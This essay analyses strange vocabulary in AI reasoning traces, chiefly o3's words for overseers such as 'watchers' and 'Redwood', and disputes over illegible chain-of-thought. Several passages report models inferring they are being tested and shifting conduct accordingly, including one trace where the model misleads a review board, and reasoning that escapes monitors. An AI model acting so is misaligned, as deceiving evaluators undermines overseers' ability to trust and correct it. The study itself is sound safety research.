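Apollo Research and OpenAI began by counting. They compared how often each word occurs in the traces with how often it occurs in general web text, using web figures from 2017, before chatbots had added much to the web. For a word w, the comparison amounts to a ratio:

S(w) = [ n_T(w) / N_T ] / [ n_W(w) / N_W ]

Here n_T(w) is the number of times w occurs in the traces, N_T is the total number of words in the traces, and n_W(w) and N_W are the same counts for the web. A word with a ratio near 1 is about as common in the traces as on the web. The researchers looked for extreme outliers.

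Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" are easy to notice in o3's reasoning. They are concentrated in its least readable passages, sometimes several in a row. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, "overshadow" appeared at up to 60,000 times its rate on the web. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen said that such words appeared at about their normal web rates at the start of capability training, and that their rates then rose steeply. He was surprised that they were more frequent, per token of reasoning, on GPQA than on alignment tests.

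The same method is bad at finding words for overseers. Suppose, with invented figures, that "watchers" occurs 4 times per million words on the web and 20 times per million in the traces, a ratio of 5. "Compile" might occur 10 times per million on the web and 500 times per million in the traces, a ratio of 50, because the model was programming. Someone reading down the list would pass many programming terms before reaching "watchers". A word that changed its meaning without becoming more frequent would not appear on the list. According to the post on OpenAI's research blog, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were difficult to identify and took extensive manual review to find.

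Reading by hand has its own bias, since people looking for talk of oversight will notice the words that fit. Other ordinary words took on special uses in the same traces without any link to oversight. For example, Schoen says that "let's craft" tends to mark the point where the model stops working things out and starts composing the reply the user will see. So a word's private use doesn't by itself show that the model is thinking about graders.

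The plainest word for an overseer may be "they", which neither method would pick out. The o3 trace about breaking a rule against writing code also contains the words "they may monitor", and the published extract has no earlier noun that "they" could refer to. A count of "watchers" will miss every passage like this, so it can't measure how often being watched comes up in the model's reasoning.

### What happened to "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

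Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked four words through the run: "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". They took every checkpoint's traces from five alignment-test scenarios and had a language model sort the uses by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the scenario's story. All four words were rare early in the run but became more frequent as training went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

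Schoen described the change on The Cognitive Revolution. Early on, "watcher" might refer to whatever checks the answer to the current problem within the scenario. Later, the model speculates that watchers may judge its answers in aggregate, a role that nobody in the scenario has.

The shift that the post presents as a change in what the words mean may only be a change in what the model was talking about. A model that thinks more about outside monitors will call them "watchers" more often without changing the word's dictionary sense. In that case, the analysis of the words largely repeats, on a smaller scale, the finding that metagaming rose during the same run. The similar shift in "reward" supports this reading, because the word already had a well-known technical sense that covers the later uses. To show semantic drift, a researcher would need to find uses that the dictionary sense no longer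 fits. "Aggregator" is a more promising candidate than "watchers", since few English speakers would use it to describe an examiner.

The analysis also pools the five scenarios. One is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the model has instructions to maximise its score. "Scoreboard" has an obvious meaning within that game. If most of the early uses of the word came from the game and most of the late ones from Log Falsification, the pooled share of outside references would rise even with the model's usage in each scenario unchanged. According to OpenAI's post, the researchers picked these five scenarios for technical reasons, and there is no principled reason to aggregate across them. A separate curve for each scenario would show whether usage changed within it.

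### "Redwood"

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, evaluated GPT-5. It noted that the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed the evaluation to other organisations "such as Redwood Research". On the face of it, GPT-5 was simply mistaken about who was testing it. Redwood is an AI safety group that studies, among other things, how to stay safe around models that might be deceptive.

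OpenAI's post suggests that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation, so it may not have been mistaken about the source. In the five scenarios from the o3 study, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The rate varied widely between scenarios, up to about 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens. The uses were broadly related to deception, evaluation or alignment. The name also appeared alongside labels such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that may never have existed.

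Taken literally, "Redwood" was wrong in these scenarios too, since they come from Apollo's tests. The looser reading treats it like "hoover", which people in Britain use for any vacuum cleaner, but the broader meaning of "Redwood" is less definite. It might cover the people who wrote a test, the data set the test came from, or all work on catching deceptive models. The evidence linking the word to deception is also weaker than it seems, because most of these scenarios are about deception and almost any noun in their traces will appear near a mention of it. A better test would be whether "Redwood" disappears from the traces when the models work on engineering problems.

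Schoen and his interviewer went through one trace from the power-seeking survey in which the model correctly decides early on that the review board's request is a disguised test of deception. Much later, it assigns the scenario to a Redwood data set of deceptive tasks, infers that the training objective is for the AI to get round the board, and misleads the board. "Redwood" is much more than a stock phrase here, because the model uses the supposed author's purpose to decide what to do. But the trace alone can't show that the model would have been honest if it had thought of a different author.

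The word "Redwood" also isn't reliable evidence that a model remembers where the scenario came from. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that models will claim to have seen a prompt before, sometimes writing "exact" in capitals, and be completely wrong. He regards this as loose, associative recall.

### Working out what a word refers to

When people ask the model about its odd vocabulary in conversation, Schoen says, it responds as if it had never seen the words. A model might also supply a meaning for any label, so a definition obtained by asking could be a guess. The survey scenario includes AIDE, the name of a real programming framework, which the researchers copied in for realism. The name had no significance for the task, but the model offered various guesses about what it stood for, often confidently.

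A reader can do better by studying the word as a field linguist would study one in an undocumented language. This means collecting its uses, classifying each by what it refers to, comparing checkpoints, and testing the resulting interpretation on new traces. All the counts in the example below are invented.

A researcher gives the same prompts to an early and a late checkpoint, keeps 1,000 traces from each, and pulls out every sentence with "watchers" in it, along with the paragraph around it. Before looking at the sentences, she writes down three categories: someone in the story, someone or something outside it, and unclear. She then shuffles the sentences so that she can't tell which checkpoint wrote them, because a reader who expects late traces to be about graders will find graders in them. After coding, she has these totals:

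| What "watchers" refers to | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the story | 12 | 40 |
| Someone or something outside it | 3 | 110 |
| Unclear | 5 | 50 |
| All uses | 20 | 200 |

Uses of the word that refer to something outside the story rose from 3 to 110, or about 37-fold. Most of that growth came from the word becoming ten times as frequent overall. The rest came from the share of uses that refer outside the story, which rose from 15% to 55%, or 3.7 times as high.

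In the worst case for the comparison, all 5 of the unclear early uses referred outside the story and none of the 50 unclear late ones did. The early share would then be 8 out of 20, or 40%, against 55% later. That is still a rise, but with only 20 early uses, the usual 95% interval for the early share runs from about 22% to 61%, so the share might not have changed. She can be far more confident that the number of outside uses went up, since it rises from 8 to 110 even in this case. She should also check how many traces the uses came from. If one late trace got stuck in a loop and wrote "watchers" sixty times, that is closer to one observation than to sixty, and counting each trace once would correct for it.

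Next, a colleague codes the 200 late uses independently, and the two agree on 82% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If both had assigned categories at random in the proportions 20%, 55% and 25%, they would have agreed on

0.20² + 0.55² + 0.25² = 0.405

of the cases. The standard correction, called Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

κ = (0.82 − 0.405) / (1 − 0.405) ≈ 0.70

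That figure is respectable, though far from perfect. A low figure would mean the categories reflect the coder more than the traces. The same check applies when one of the coders is a language model, as in the o3 study.

So far she has only described the traces she started with. To test her interpretation, she writes down that "watchers" means whoever might check the model's conduct from outside the story, then takes new traces from a different kind of task. She blanks out the word and asks someone who hasn't seen the codes to choose among "graders", "guards", "users", "numbers" and "nothing fits". She does the same with an unrelated noun such as "files", in case the reader picks "graders" for every gap. If the reader chooses "graders" most often for "watchers" but not for "files", the result supports her interpretation, which the test could have contradicted.

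According to Schoen, o3 usually uses "gating" to name the rule in Sandbagging QA that a high score prevents deployment. Anyone can look up the rule in the scenario's documents and see that the word fits. Words for unseen overseers are harder to interpret because there is no document to consult. A careful coder would also leave out prompts that are themselves about evaluation, because of nostalgebraist's objection to the line between inside and outside.

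### Does "watchers" name an overseer?

The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* reports that "watchers" apparently means human overseers and that "fudge" means sabotage. Its reading of "watchers" is more specific than the evidence supports. The o3 analysis found references to oversight or feedback outside the story, which might come from a person, a monitoring program or a set of hidden tests. A model that can't distinguish between these could use one word for all of them.

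A gloss like this can also mislead readers when they apply it. One published line of o3's reasoning reads "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers". Nothing in the line supports any particular reading, so a strict coder would mark it as unclear, but a monitor that has learned the gloss might flag it as a remark about human overseers. If coders count such lines as references to overseers because of the gloss, the count will seem to confirm the gloss whatever the model was doing.

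"Watchers" reportedly appears very often on GPQA too, which is the biggest problem for the overseer reading, because a question about organic chemistry has no story in which anyone could be watching. Perhaps the word is just a tic. But GPQA is a test, and o3 learned to reason on problems that were scored at the end, so a thought about someone checking the answer would be accurate there. Very little is publicly known about what the uses refer to, which is the evidence needed to settle the question. In one respect GPQA would be the best place to find out, because its questions have almost no characters to confuse someone classifying the uses, so nearly every use must refer to something outside the question or to nothing.

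There is an intermediate possibility. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, nostalgebraist distinguishes between reflexes that training has instilled and the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex was presumably useful in training and now persists where it serves no purpose. Applied to vocabulary, this would mean that o3 had learned to write about watchers when a task looks like a test, much as some people touch wood, without working out each time who might be watching. The three readings lead to different expectations:

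| Where to look | A word for an overseer | A reflex in test-like tasks | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Sentences about how someone will check the answer | The word appears with little detail about checking | The word appears in repeated strings |
| Tasks where the model otherwise ignores oversight | Few uses | Few uses, unless the task looks like a test | About as many uses as elsewhere |
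| Sentences with the word deleted | Many lose their subject | Many lose their subject | Little changes |
| Tasks with a different checker | What the model writes about watchers changes | The same remarks continue | No relation |

Schoen has identified tasks suitable for the second row. The o3 checkpoint hardly reasoned about oversight on very simple programming exercises or in single-turn chats about AI research. If "watchers" were as common in these tasks as elsewhere, it would be doubtful that the word refers to overseers.

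On present evidence, filler is the least likely of the three readings for "watchers", at least in the alignment scenarios. The share of outside references changed in a consistent direction over training, and Schoen considers the word's reference fairly coherent. The word can also be the subject of a verb such as "judge", where it names someone who is doing something. "Marinade", by contrast, looks like a verbal tic, since 100 of its 114 occurrences in one published set of o3's sandbagging traces are inside the same string of words. Choosing between the overseer reading and the reflex reading is harder. The evidence in the last row of the table would help most, but getting it requires an experiment.

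Few people can run these checks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b doesn't have the peculiar vocabulary, which Schoen regrets because outside researchers could otherwise have studied it directly. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that his group had no public results on what happens inside the network when these words appear. How far the pattern extends to other developers is unclear. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and more jargon-heavy than that of earlier models, but the jargon may have nothing to do with overseers.

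### The dispute over "illusions"

"Illusions" sounds more sinister than "watchers", and people who have read the same traces disagree about what it means. One alignment researcher thought it seemed to refer to mistakes the model had made earlier in its reasoning, and guessed that nothing very spooky was going on. Schoen strongly disagreed, saying that the word's uses varied too widely and depended too much on context to support that reading, though he wasn't claiming anything spooky either. Other readers see the word next to talk of hidden tests and naturally think of deception.

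Schoen once hoped to compile a dictionary of such words but gave up because their meanings depended too heavily on context. By his informal estimate, o3's odd terms make sense about a third of the time. The uses of "illusions" that make sense are the ones closest to normal English, such as having "illusions of passing" a test. He warned of a streetlight effect, in which researchers can interpret only the uses that resemble English and so may conclude that the rest mean something similar.

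A single example can reveal little about what a phrase means. In an extract from the power-seeking survey, the o3 checkpoint writes that "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test", and the extract breaks off there. Replacing "makes illusions" with "makes mistakes" or "deceives" doesn't make the sentence any clearer, and removing the bracketed words doesn't seem to leave a gap.

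Across many traces, though, the readings predict different patterns. If "illusions" means the model's own mistakes, it should appear mostly just after slips in arithmetic or fact, often before a correction, and on science questions as well as alignment tests. If it means deception, it should be common where the model has something to hide and rare in chemistry. Schoen's finding that the odd words as a group are more frequent on GPQA therefore counts against deception as the main meaning. It doesn't establish that the word means mistakes, because meaningless repetition would also be common on hard questions with long traces. The word could also have several meanings and still refer to deception in the few traces where that matters most.

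"Watchers" and "illusions" need separate treatment even when they appear in the same sentence. The use of "watchers" moderately supports the claim that the model's words refer to its overseers, if that loosely means whatever might be checking. "Redwood" also provides some support, but it shows that a model can think about its examiner and be wrong about who that is. "Illusions" supports neither that claim nor any particular account of hidden motives. Cases like the Redwood trace suggest that beliefs about the overseer may guide behaviour, but the vocabulary provides no comparison with what the model would otherwise have done.

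### "Myself" and "ChatGPT"

Evidence for the claim that the model represents itself as the thing that gets scored would have to come from how it uses "myself", rather than from its words for overseers. Schoen's impression, which he called speculative, is that o3 uses "myself" for whatever is writing the private reasoning and treats "ChatGPT" as someone else. One trace from Sandbagging QA contains the phrase "Myself (analysis channel)". The analysis channel is the part of the output that holds the reasoning trace.

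The distinction between "myself" and ChatGPT seems to affect how the model reasons about the prisoner's dilemma. Schoen says the model reasons that it is "myself" and is probably playing against ChatGPT. It concludes that ChatGPT will cooperate because it was trained with human feedback, and that "myself" can defect. In some traces, it then considers that another ChatGPT will be punished for the defection, but decides not to care because it will get its reward and then vanish.

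This is a paraphrase of a few traces from one scenario that strongly pushes the model to maximise its own score. It appears to show the unequal treatment of self and others that the claim needs, but any competent player of the game would separate its own payoff from its opponent's. The remark about vanishing goes further than the game requires, since a player has no reason under the rules to think about what happens to it afterwards. Testing whether it reflects more than a turn of phrase would require coding uses of "myself", with the same care that "watchers" requires, across tasks that have no opponent and no payoffs.

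## How reasoning becomes hard to read, and whether the odd text does any work

A reader can usually guess roughly what "watchers" means because the sentence around it is close to English, but in many of o3's passages the rest of the sentence is no clearer than the odd word. Researchers call such text illegible, but they use the term for several things that probably have different causes.

### Four kinds of hard-to-read text

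A familiar word may take on a new use. In the o3 trace about the rule against writing code, published on OpenAI's research blog, the checkpoint refers to the risk that someone "can inspect vantage of conversation". "Vantage" might mean the record of the conversation, or a view of it. Because the grammar is nearly normal, a hurried reader could miss that the word's meaning is uncertain. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) describe a much smaller model they trained on school mathematics, which confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming one. They treat this as a change in what the words refer to, though a weak model may simply have muddled the problem.

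A model may also write in shorthand. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who has read hundreds of traces from open models, gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces began in fairly complete sentences, but later the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg". This shorthand didn't save tokens, although it looks like compression and DeepSeek had penalised long traces in training. "Dg" takes two tokens, one more than "Dog", and when 1a3orn restored the full words in a passage of 92 tokens, it shrank to 89. The model was apparently imitating the way people write hasty notes.

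A trace may switch between languages, as in "the ratio of相似 triangles", where the Chinese word means "similar". Anyone who reads both languages can follow it.

Finally, a trace may contain repeated or random tokens. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A trace from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The o3 line comes from a small set of words that o3 uses often, whereas the R1 line looks like words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Nostalgebraist calls text like the R1 line "token soup".

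A translator can translate the Chinese word and a patient reader can expand the shorthand, but the jumbled tokens may have no meaning to recover. Many studies nevertheless use a judge model to give each trace a single legibility score, so a terse but sensible trace can score the same as one that contains some gibberish.

### Switching between languages

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by outcome-based reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. Sullivan and Koller write that DeepSeek reported "poor readability and language mixing" in R1-Zero's traces, which switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with readable worked examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the traces easier to read but lowered the model's performance.

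Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for when in training language mixing begins. They used English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the Chinese version, the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages on 14.8% of problems, and the version trained for conversation on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model that had gone through outcome-based training, did so on 77.4%. Its rate on the English problems was only 0.6%, so nearly all its mixing was Chinese reasoning that switched into English.

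Li and colleagues also followed a smaller model through its training. Mixing became more common with more reinforcement learning because mixed attempts tended to beat single-language attempts at the same problem. But their results for DeepSeek's models conflict with DeepSeek's own account. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%. They suggest this may be because they had the models always pick the most probable next token, whereas models in ordinary use pick partly at random.

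Researchers tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning on Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model seems to have a general habit of switching to English, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Part of the drop on MATH500 may also come from the blocking itself, which forces the model into sentences it wouldn't normally write. Some switches are clearly useful, though. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two each and are more ambiguous.

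*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that language mixing in the reasoning trace increases with task difficulty, while the final answer mostly stays in the user's language. We would expect this if training scored only the answer.

OpenAI's models do this too. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, but they were more frequent where the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. A high rate could therefore mean that the model is choosing convenient words, that it is stuck, or both.

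### The disputed measurement on DeepSeek R1

Most of the public evidence for truly garbled reasoning comes from OpenAI's models. An important exception is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Arun Jose, who posts online as Jozdien. He gave R1 100 questions from GPQA, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier, with the answer options removed. He collected three traces per question and had GPT-4o rate their illegibility. The average rating was about 4.3, and by the paper's count 29.4% of traces scored above 7.

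R1's weights are public, so any company can host the model and rent out access to it. Nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and found its reasoning fluent even when it was long, so he suspected a badly configured server. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he reran Jose's code on Novita instead of the original host, Targon.

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
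| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were merely clumsy, and the judge criticized their repetition and chemical notation. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the network's weights in the same 8-bit format, so the difference doesn't seem to come from quantization. Quantization stores weights with less precision so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run.

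The accuracy figures are the best evidence that Targon's server was at fault. R1 answered more accurately on Novita, where the garbled text was gone, especially on questions whose original traces were least legible. Where those traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. If the garbled text had helped R1 reason, its absence should have lowered accuracy. No official DeepSeek version was left to compare the two with, but a damaged copy of R1 is unlikely to have beaten an intact one.

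Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested how well each host's copy performed before relying on it. He had also heard that the judge gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, although he thought this was a smaller problem.

He still considers some of his other results interesting, mainly those suggesting that the models make some use of illegible text. In one experiment he took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between a trace's legibility and whether its answer was right. On many individual questions, though, legible traces did noticeably better or worse than illegible ones. He also thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

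Jose's one reservation about the re-run was that a garbled passage might be worse than clear reasoning but still better than no reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed that he had tested only whether it was worse than clear reasoning. He suspected that the gibberish was also no better than no reasoning, but called this a hunch.

### Training small models to write nonsense

A project in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research mentoring programme, tried to produce illegible reasoning on purpose. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the team gave two small models trained to imitate R1 further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and varied three settings.

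One setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how adventurous the model is when it picks the next token. If the network gives token i a score sᵢ, the chance of picking it at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

Raising the sampling temperature T flattens the distribution, and because a vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens, a modest increase can have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose one sensible word competes with 100,000 junk tokens and is 100 million times as likely as each of them at T = 1. The chance of getting a junk token is then about 0.1%, but it rises to about 7% at T = 1.3 and about 32% at T = 1.5.

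Something similar happened in training. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unlikely text, the models' traces gradually filled with computer code and foreign scripts, while accuracy on school-level problems held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, little or no nonsense appeared. On a larger and harder set of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced nonsense without the extra reward. After about 64,000 problems, the model still wrote some nonsense when the team sampled from it at a temperature of 1. One such trace reads "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting". The model then adds four trees to six and gets the right answer.

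The team also rewarded divergence from the starting model. Developers often do the opposite, and subtract a penalty for divergence from the score, so that training maximises

E[R] − β · D(π, π₀),

where R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and D is a measure of how far apart they are. With a negative β, the model earns extra by moving away. The models often solved the problem in plain English and then added a long tail of junk, in one case hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. When the team trained with a low temperature of 0.3, the traces often stayed readable to the end despite the reward for divergence.

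The third setting used length budgets, which the team had hoped would produce a compressed private code, but they did not. In a short run with a budget of 10 tokens, the model cut its responses only to about 270 tokens and answered 86.5% of problems correctly. In a much longer run with a budget of 50, it learned to hit 50 tokens almost exactly and mostly stopped calculating. In one problem, runner A covers 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats runner B by 7 seconds, and the model had to find the gap in metres. B needs 25 seconds, so the gap is 56 metres. The model's trace was readable but contained no reasoning, and it asserted twice that the answer was 14 metres.

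The authors think the useful reasoning stayed readable because the models had easier ways to satisfy each pressure. Junk at the end of a trace gets the reward for divergence without affecting the calculation before it. At high temperature, the nonsense mostly replaced names and connecting phrases, so the model could ignore it, and the steps needed for the answer were still in plain words. The authors also suggest that a wildly misplaced token may be easier to ignore than a plausible wrong word, because the plausible word would influence what the model writes next.

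These results are only mildly reassuring about larger models, because the small models began with readable traces and ordinary English was good enough for the problems they faced. A temperature of 1.5 is also unrealistic, as the authors acknowledge. In the comments, a reader reported a different result from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that he had trained to forecast events, penalising traces that strayed from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens, with a wide margin, gave normal prose, about 1,000 gave strange prose, and about 1,600 gave gibberish. He had deleted the logs, so nobody can check this. But the model's traces had been getting shorter before he added the penalty, apparently because reasoning didn't help on such a hard task. He had therefore probably forced it to write more than it needed to. Length rules may produce odd text by making models pad their traces, even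 if they don't produce a code.

### Whether the odd text does any work

Odd text could help a model by carrying information that the model uses later. It could also help merely by adding tokens, since the network performs another round of computation for every token it writes, whatever the token means.

Editing a trace can show what its odd passages contribute. In an invented example, a model gets 60% of answers right when it continues from its own traces, and 40% when the odd passages are deleted. If replacing each deleted token with a full stop brings accuracy back to 58%, the passages mostly helped by giving the model more computation before it answered. If the full stops don't help but a plain English paraphrase brings accuracy back to 60%, the passages carried information that English could have carried equally well. It would be worrying if no paraphrase worked either, because the model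 would then be relying on something a reader can't recover.

When Jose deleted the illegible text from R1's traces, accuracy fell considerably. Schoen takes this as evidence that illegible text can do something, but also notes that paraphrasing the illegible sections restored performance in some cases. The SPAR team points out that a model has never practised on traces with gaps, so it may do worse after a deletion whatever the missing text contained. The hosting fault makes Jose's result even harder to interpret. If a misconfigured server inserted the gibberish more or less at random, it probably held nothing useful, and the drop in accuracy more likely came from the gap or from sensible words deleted along with the gibberish.

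*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* proposes a better test but does not run it. A researcher would train one copy of the starting model on the odd traces unchanged and another on the same traces with the nonsense removed, so that each copy practises on the kind of text it will write. If the first copy does better, the nonsense was useful.

Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that the long repetitions in o3's reasoning probably do nothing. One trace repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, which would be a very inefficient way to think. The two disagree about the rest of the odd text. Schoen maintains that some of the odd terms are useful to the model even though readers can't understand them, and that nostalgebraist is relying on private impressions to dispute published results. The editing tests would help settle this, but outside researchers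 can't run them because they can't insert altered reasoning into o3.

A commenter on the SPAR project suggested that once gibberish is present, a model might gradually learn to use it, because using it occasionally works better than never using it. The gibberish would then be useless in a short training run but become useful in a long one, even if no one had rewarded concealment.

### The dispute over causes

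Schoen argues that outcome-based training leads to semantic drift unless the developer does something to prevent it. He compares the late o3 checkpoint's prose to the notes he types on his phone, in a shorthand that has evolved over time and that others probably couldn't read. He doesn't claim that models invent a new language. When a model's traces are in tidy English, he suspects that the developer has trained on traces, either by rewarding good-looking reasoning or by starting the model from an earlier model's cleaned-up traces.

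Nostalgebraist thinks o3's strange reasoning is an exception. He has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families and found nothing nearly as strange, although some of those models are more capable than o3 and some probably had more reinforcement learning. In his view, the pressure to reach right answers does little to determine the style of the reasoning, which varies with the details of training and the text the model starts from. A good starting point may be enough to keep the reasoning readable.

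1a3orn largely agrees. He thinks o3's repetitions are a flaw, and that a better training method would remove them and improve both readability and performance. He also warns against treating GPT-5's use of some of o3's peculiar words as separate evidence, because he guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's traces. He counted only two independent sources of evidence for truly alien reasoning, OpenAI's models and Jose's paper, and the paper's R1 result has since failed to hold up. He once suspected that the published o3 extracts were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew this when another commenter pointed to the word counts.

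Much of the argument is about what counts as evidence. Schoen argued that a model should not count as evidence for either side if outsiders don't know whether its developer trained on its traces. That seems fair, but it rules out most of the models on nostalgebraist's list and all but very few on Schoen's. Nostalgebraist objected that no trace could count against Schoen's view if illegible traces support it and legible ones can always be attributed to unseen intervention. Schoen answered that nostalgebraist was mixing up several kinds of legibility and several kinds of training pressure.

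Developers have disclosed only a little about training on traces:

- DeepSeek used readable examples and a language reward for R1, and a length penalty and a language reward for V3.2.
- OpenAI trained o3 during its safety training to imitate example traces.
- Anthropic, by nostalgebraist's account, rewarded traces directly in models before Claude 4.5 and then stopped, though later models still began by imitating traces from earlier ones. In several recent models, some graders also saw the traces by accident.

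Schoen and nostalgebraist each cite Anthropic's readable traces in support of their own view. Schoen attributes them to pressure that carried over from one model generation to the next, while nostalgebraist attributes them to a good starting point. Both explanations could be true of the same model, since earlier pressure may have produced the good starting point. The two disagree about what happens when a model that starts out with readable traces goes through a great deal of outcome-based training without direct pressure on those traces.

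The history of o3's repeated filler is hard to explain with simple versions of either view. Schoen compared traces from before and after safety training and found that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" had grown mostly during safety training. The capabilities-focused run had introduced new terms and new uses of old ones, but not these long repetitions. So the field's most notorious gibberish mostly did not come from outcome-based training. This surprised Schoen, and nostalgebraist added that safety training was a known case of training on traces, yet it had made them less readable. Schoen objected that training a model to imitate example traces differs from rewarding traces that look good, so a surprising result from one is no guide to the other. Nostalgebraist still finds the traces from before safety training less readable than those of any other model he has worked with.

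Useless habits can also spread by luck. In the earlier example of eight attempts, three passed and got a weight of +0.625 each, and five failed and got −0.375 each. Suppose an odd word that has no effect on success appears in two of the eight. There are 28 ways to place it. In 3 of them both attempts passed, and training pushes the word up by 1.25. In 15 of them one passed and one failed, for a push of +0.25. In the other 10 both failed, for a push of −0.75. The average is

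(3 × 1.25 + 15 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.75) / 28 = 0.

The word has no steady tendency to spread or disappear, but any single batch can make it more or less common, and a score that depends only on the answer doesn't reverse the change. This drift would explain how odd vocabulary can accumulate without being useful, and why two training runs might end up with different oddities. It doesn't explain why o3 drifted so much further than other models.

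### What theory and small experiments add

Sullivan and Koller try to put the argument on a formal footing. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt x, π is the model's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model gives lower probability to what people would write. They prove that training by imitation puts a ceiling on drift, because the examples stay at a fixed distance from human writing. Outcome-based training has no ceiling, because the trace doesn't enter the score. As they point out, this means only that drift can happen. It doesn't show that drift will happen, and other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

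Their boldest theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. But their measure covers answers as well as traces, and a model can score badly on it while writing perfectly clear prose. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time. A model writes only traces that people might write, in the same style, but favours the ones that lead to the right answer, so that it succeeds with probability q. Its drift on this problem is then

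0.9 · ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − q)).

This comes to about 0.14 at q = 0.99 and 0.60 at q = 0.9999, and it goes to infinity as q approaches 1. By this definition, the model drifts without limit because it stops making human mistakes, even though a reader would have no trouble with any of its traces. Sullivan and Koller recognise that changes in the answers alone can produce this result. They reply that on problems people can't solve, a human-sounding trace that ends in a right answer must have changed its meaning. That argument is somewhat persuasive for problems far beyond human ability, but it doesn't show that a model has to become illegible to improve on problems that people sometimes solve.

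Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on school mathematics in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by outcome-based reinforcement learning, with five runs of each for every model. To measure readability, they cut each trace off at ten points and asked other small models to guess the final answer from the text before the cut, without seeing the question. On their summary measure, a negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation. Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02. The scores changed little when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

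For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another's traces than models from separate imitation runs did. This suggests that each reinforcement learning run changed the traces in a different way, as one would expect if chance played a large part.

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen avoided drift because the task was not new to it. Before training, it already produced a correct answer about 61% of the time but often failed to stop after it, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started below 10% and had to learn new behaviour. On this account, drift is a side effect of learning to do something the model couldn't do before.

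These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Two models' traces drifted when nothing constrained them, as Schoen would expect, but the traces of the third model, which had the best start, did not. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only three models and one set of problems, and the drift never approached o3's. The measure may also give a low score to a clear trace that doesn't reach its result until the last line. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that outcome-based training can make traces easier to monitor, but that this depends heavily on the training data, which is another reason not to expect a single rule.

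### An experiment that would separate the views

Settling this disagreement would take a capable model that starts with readable traces and then goes through long outcome-based training on hard problems, with no reward, penalty or imitation step applied to the traces. Schoen's view implies that the meanings of words in the traces would still shift. Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would expect the traces to stay mostly readable if the model's starting point was good enough.

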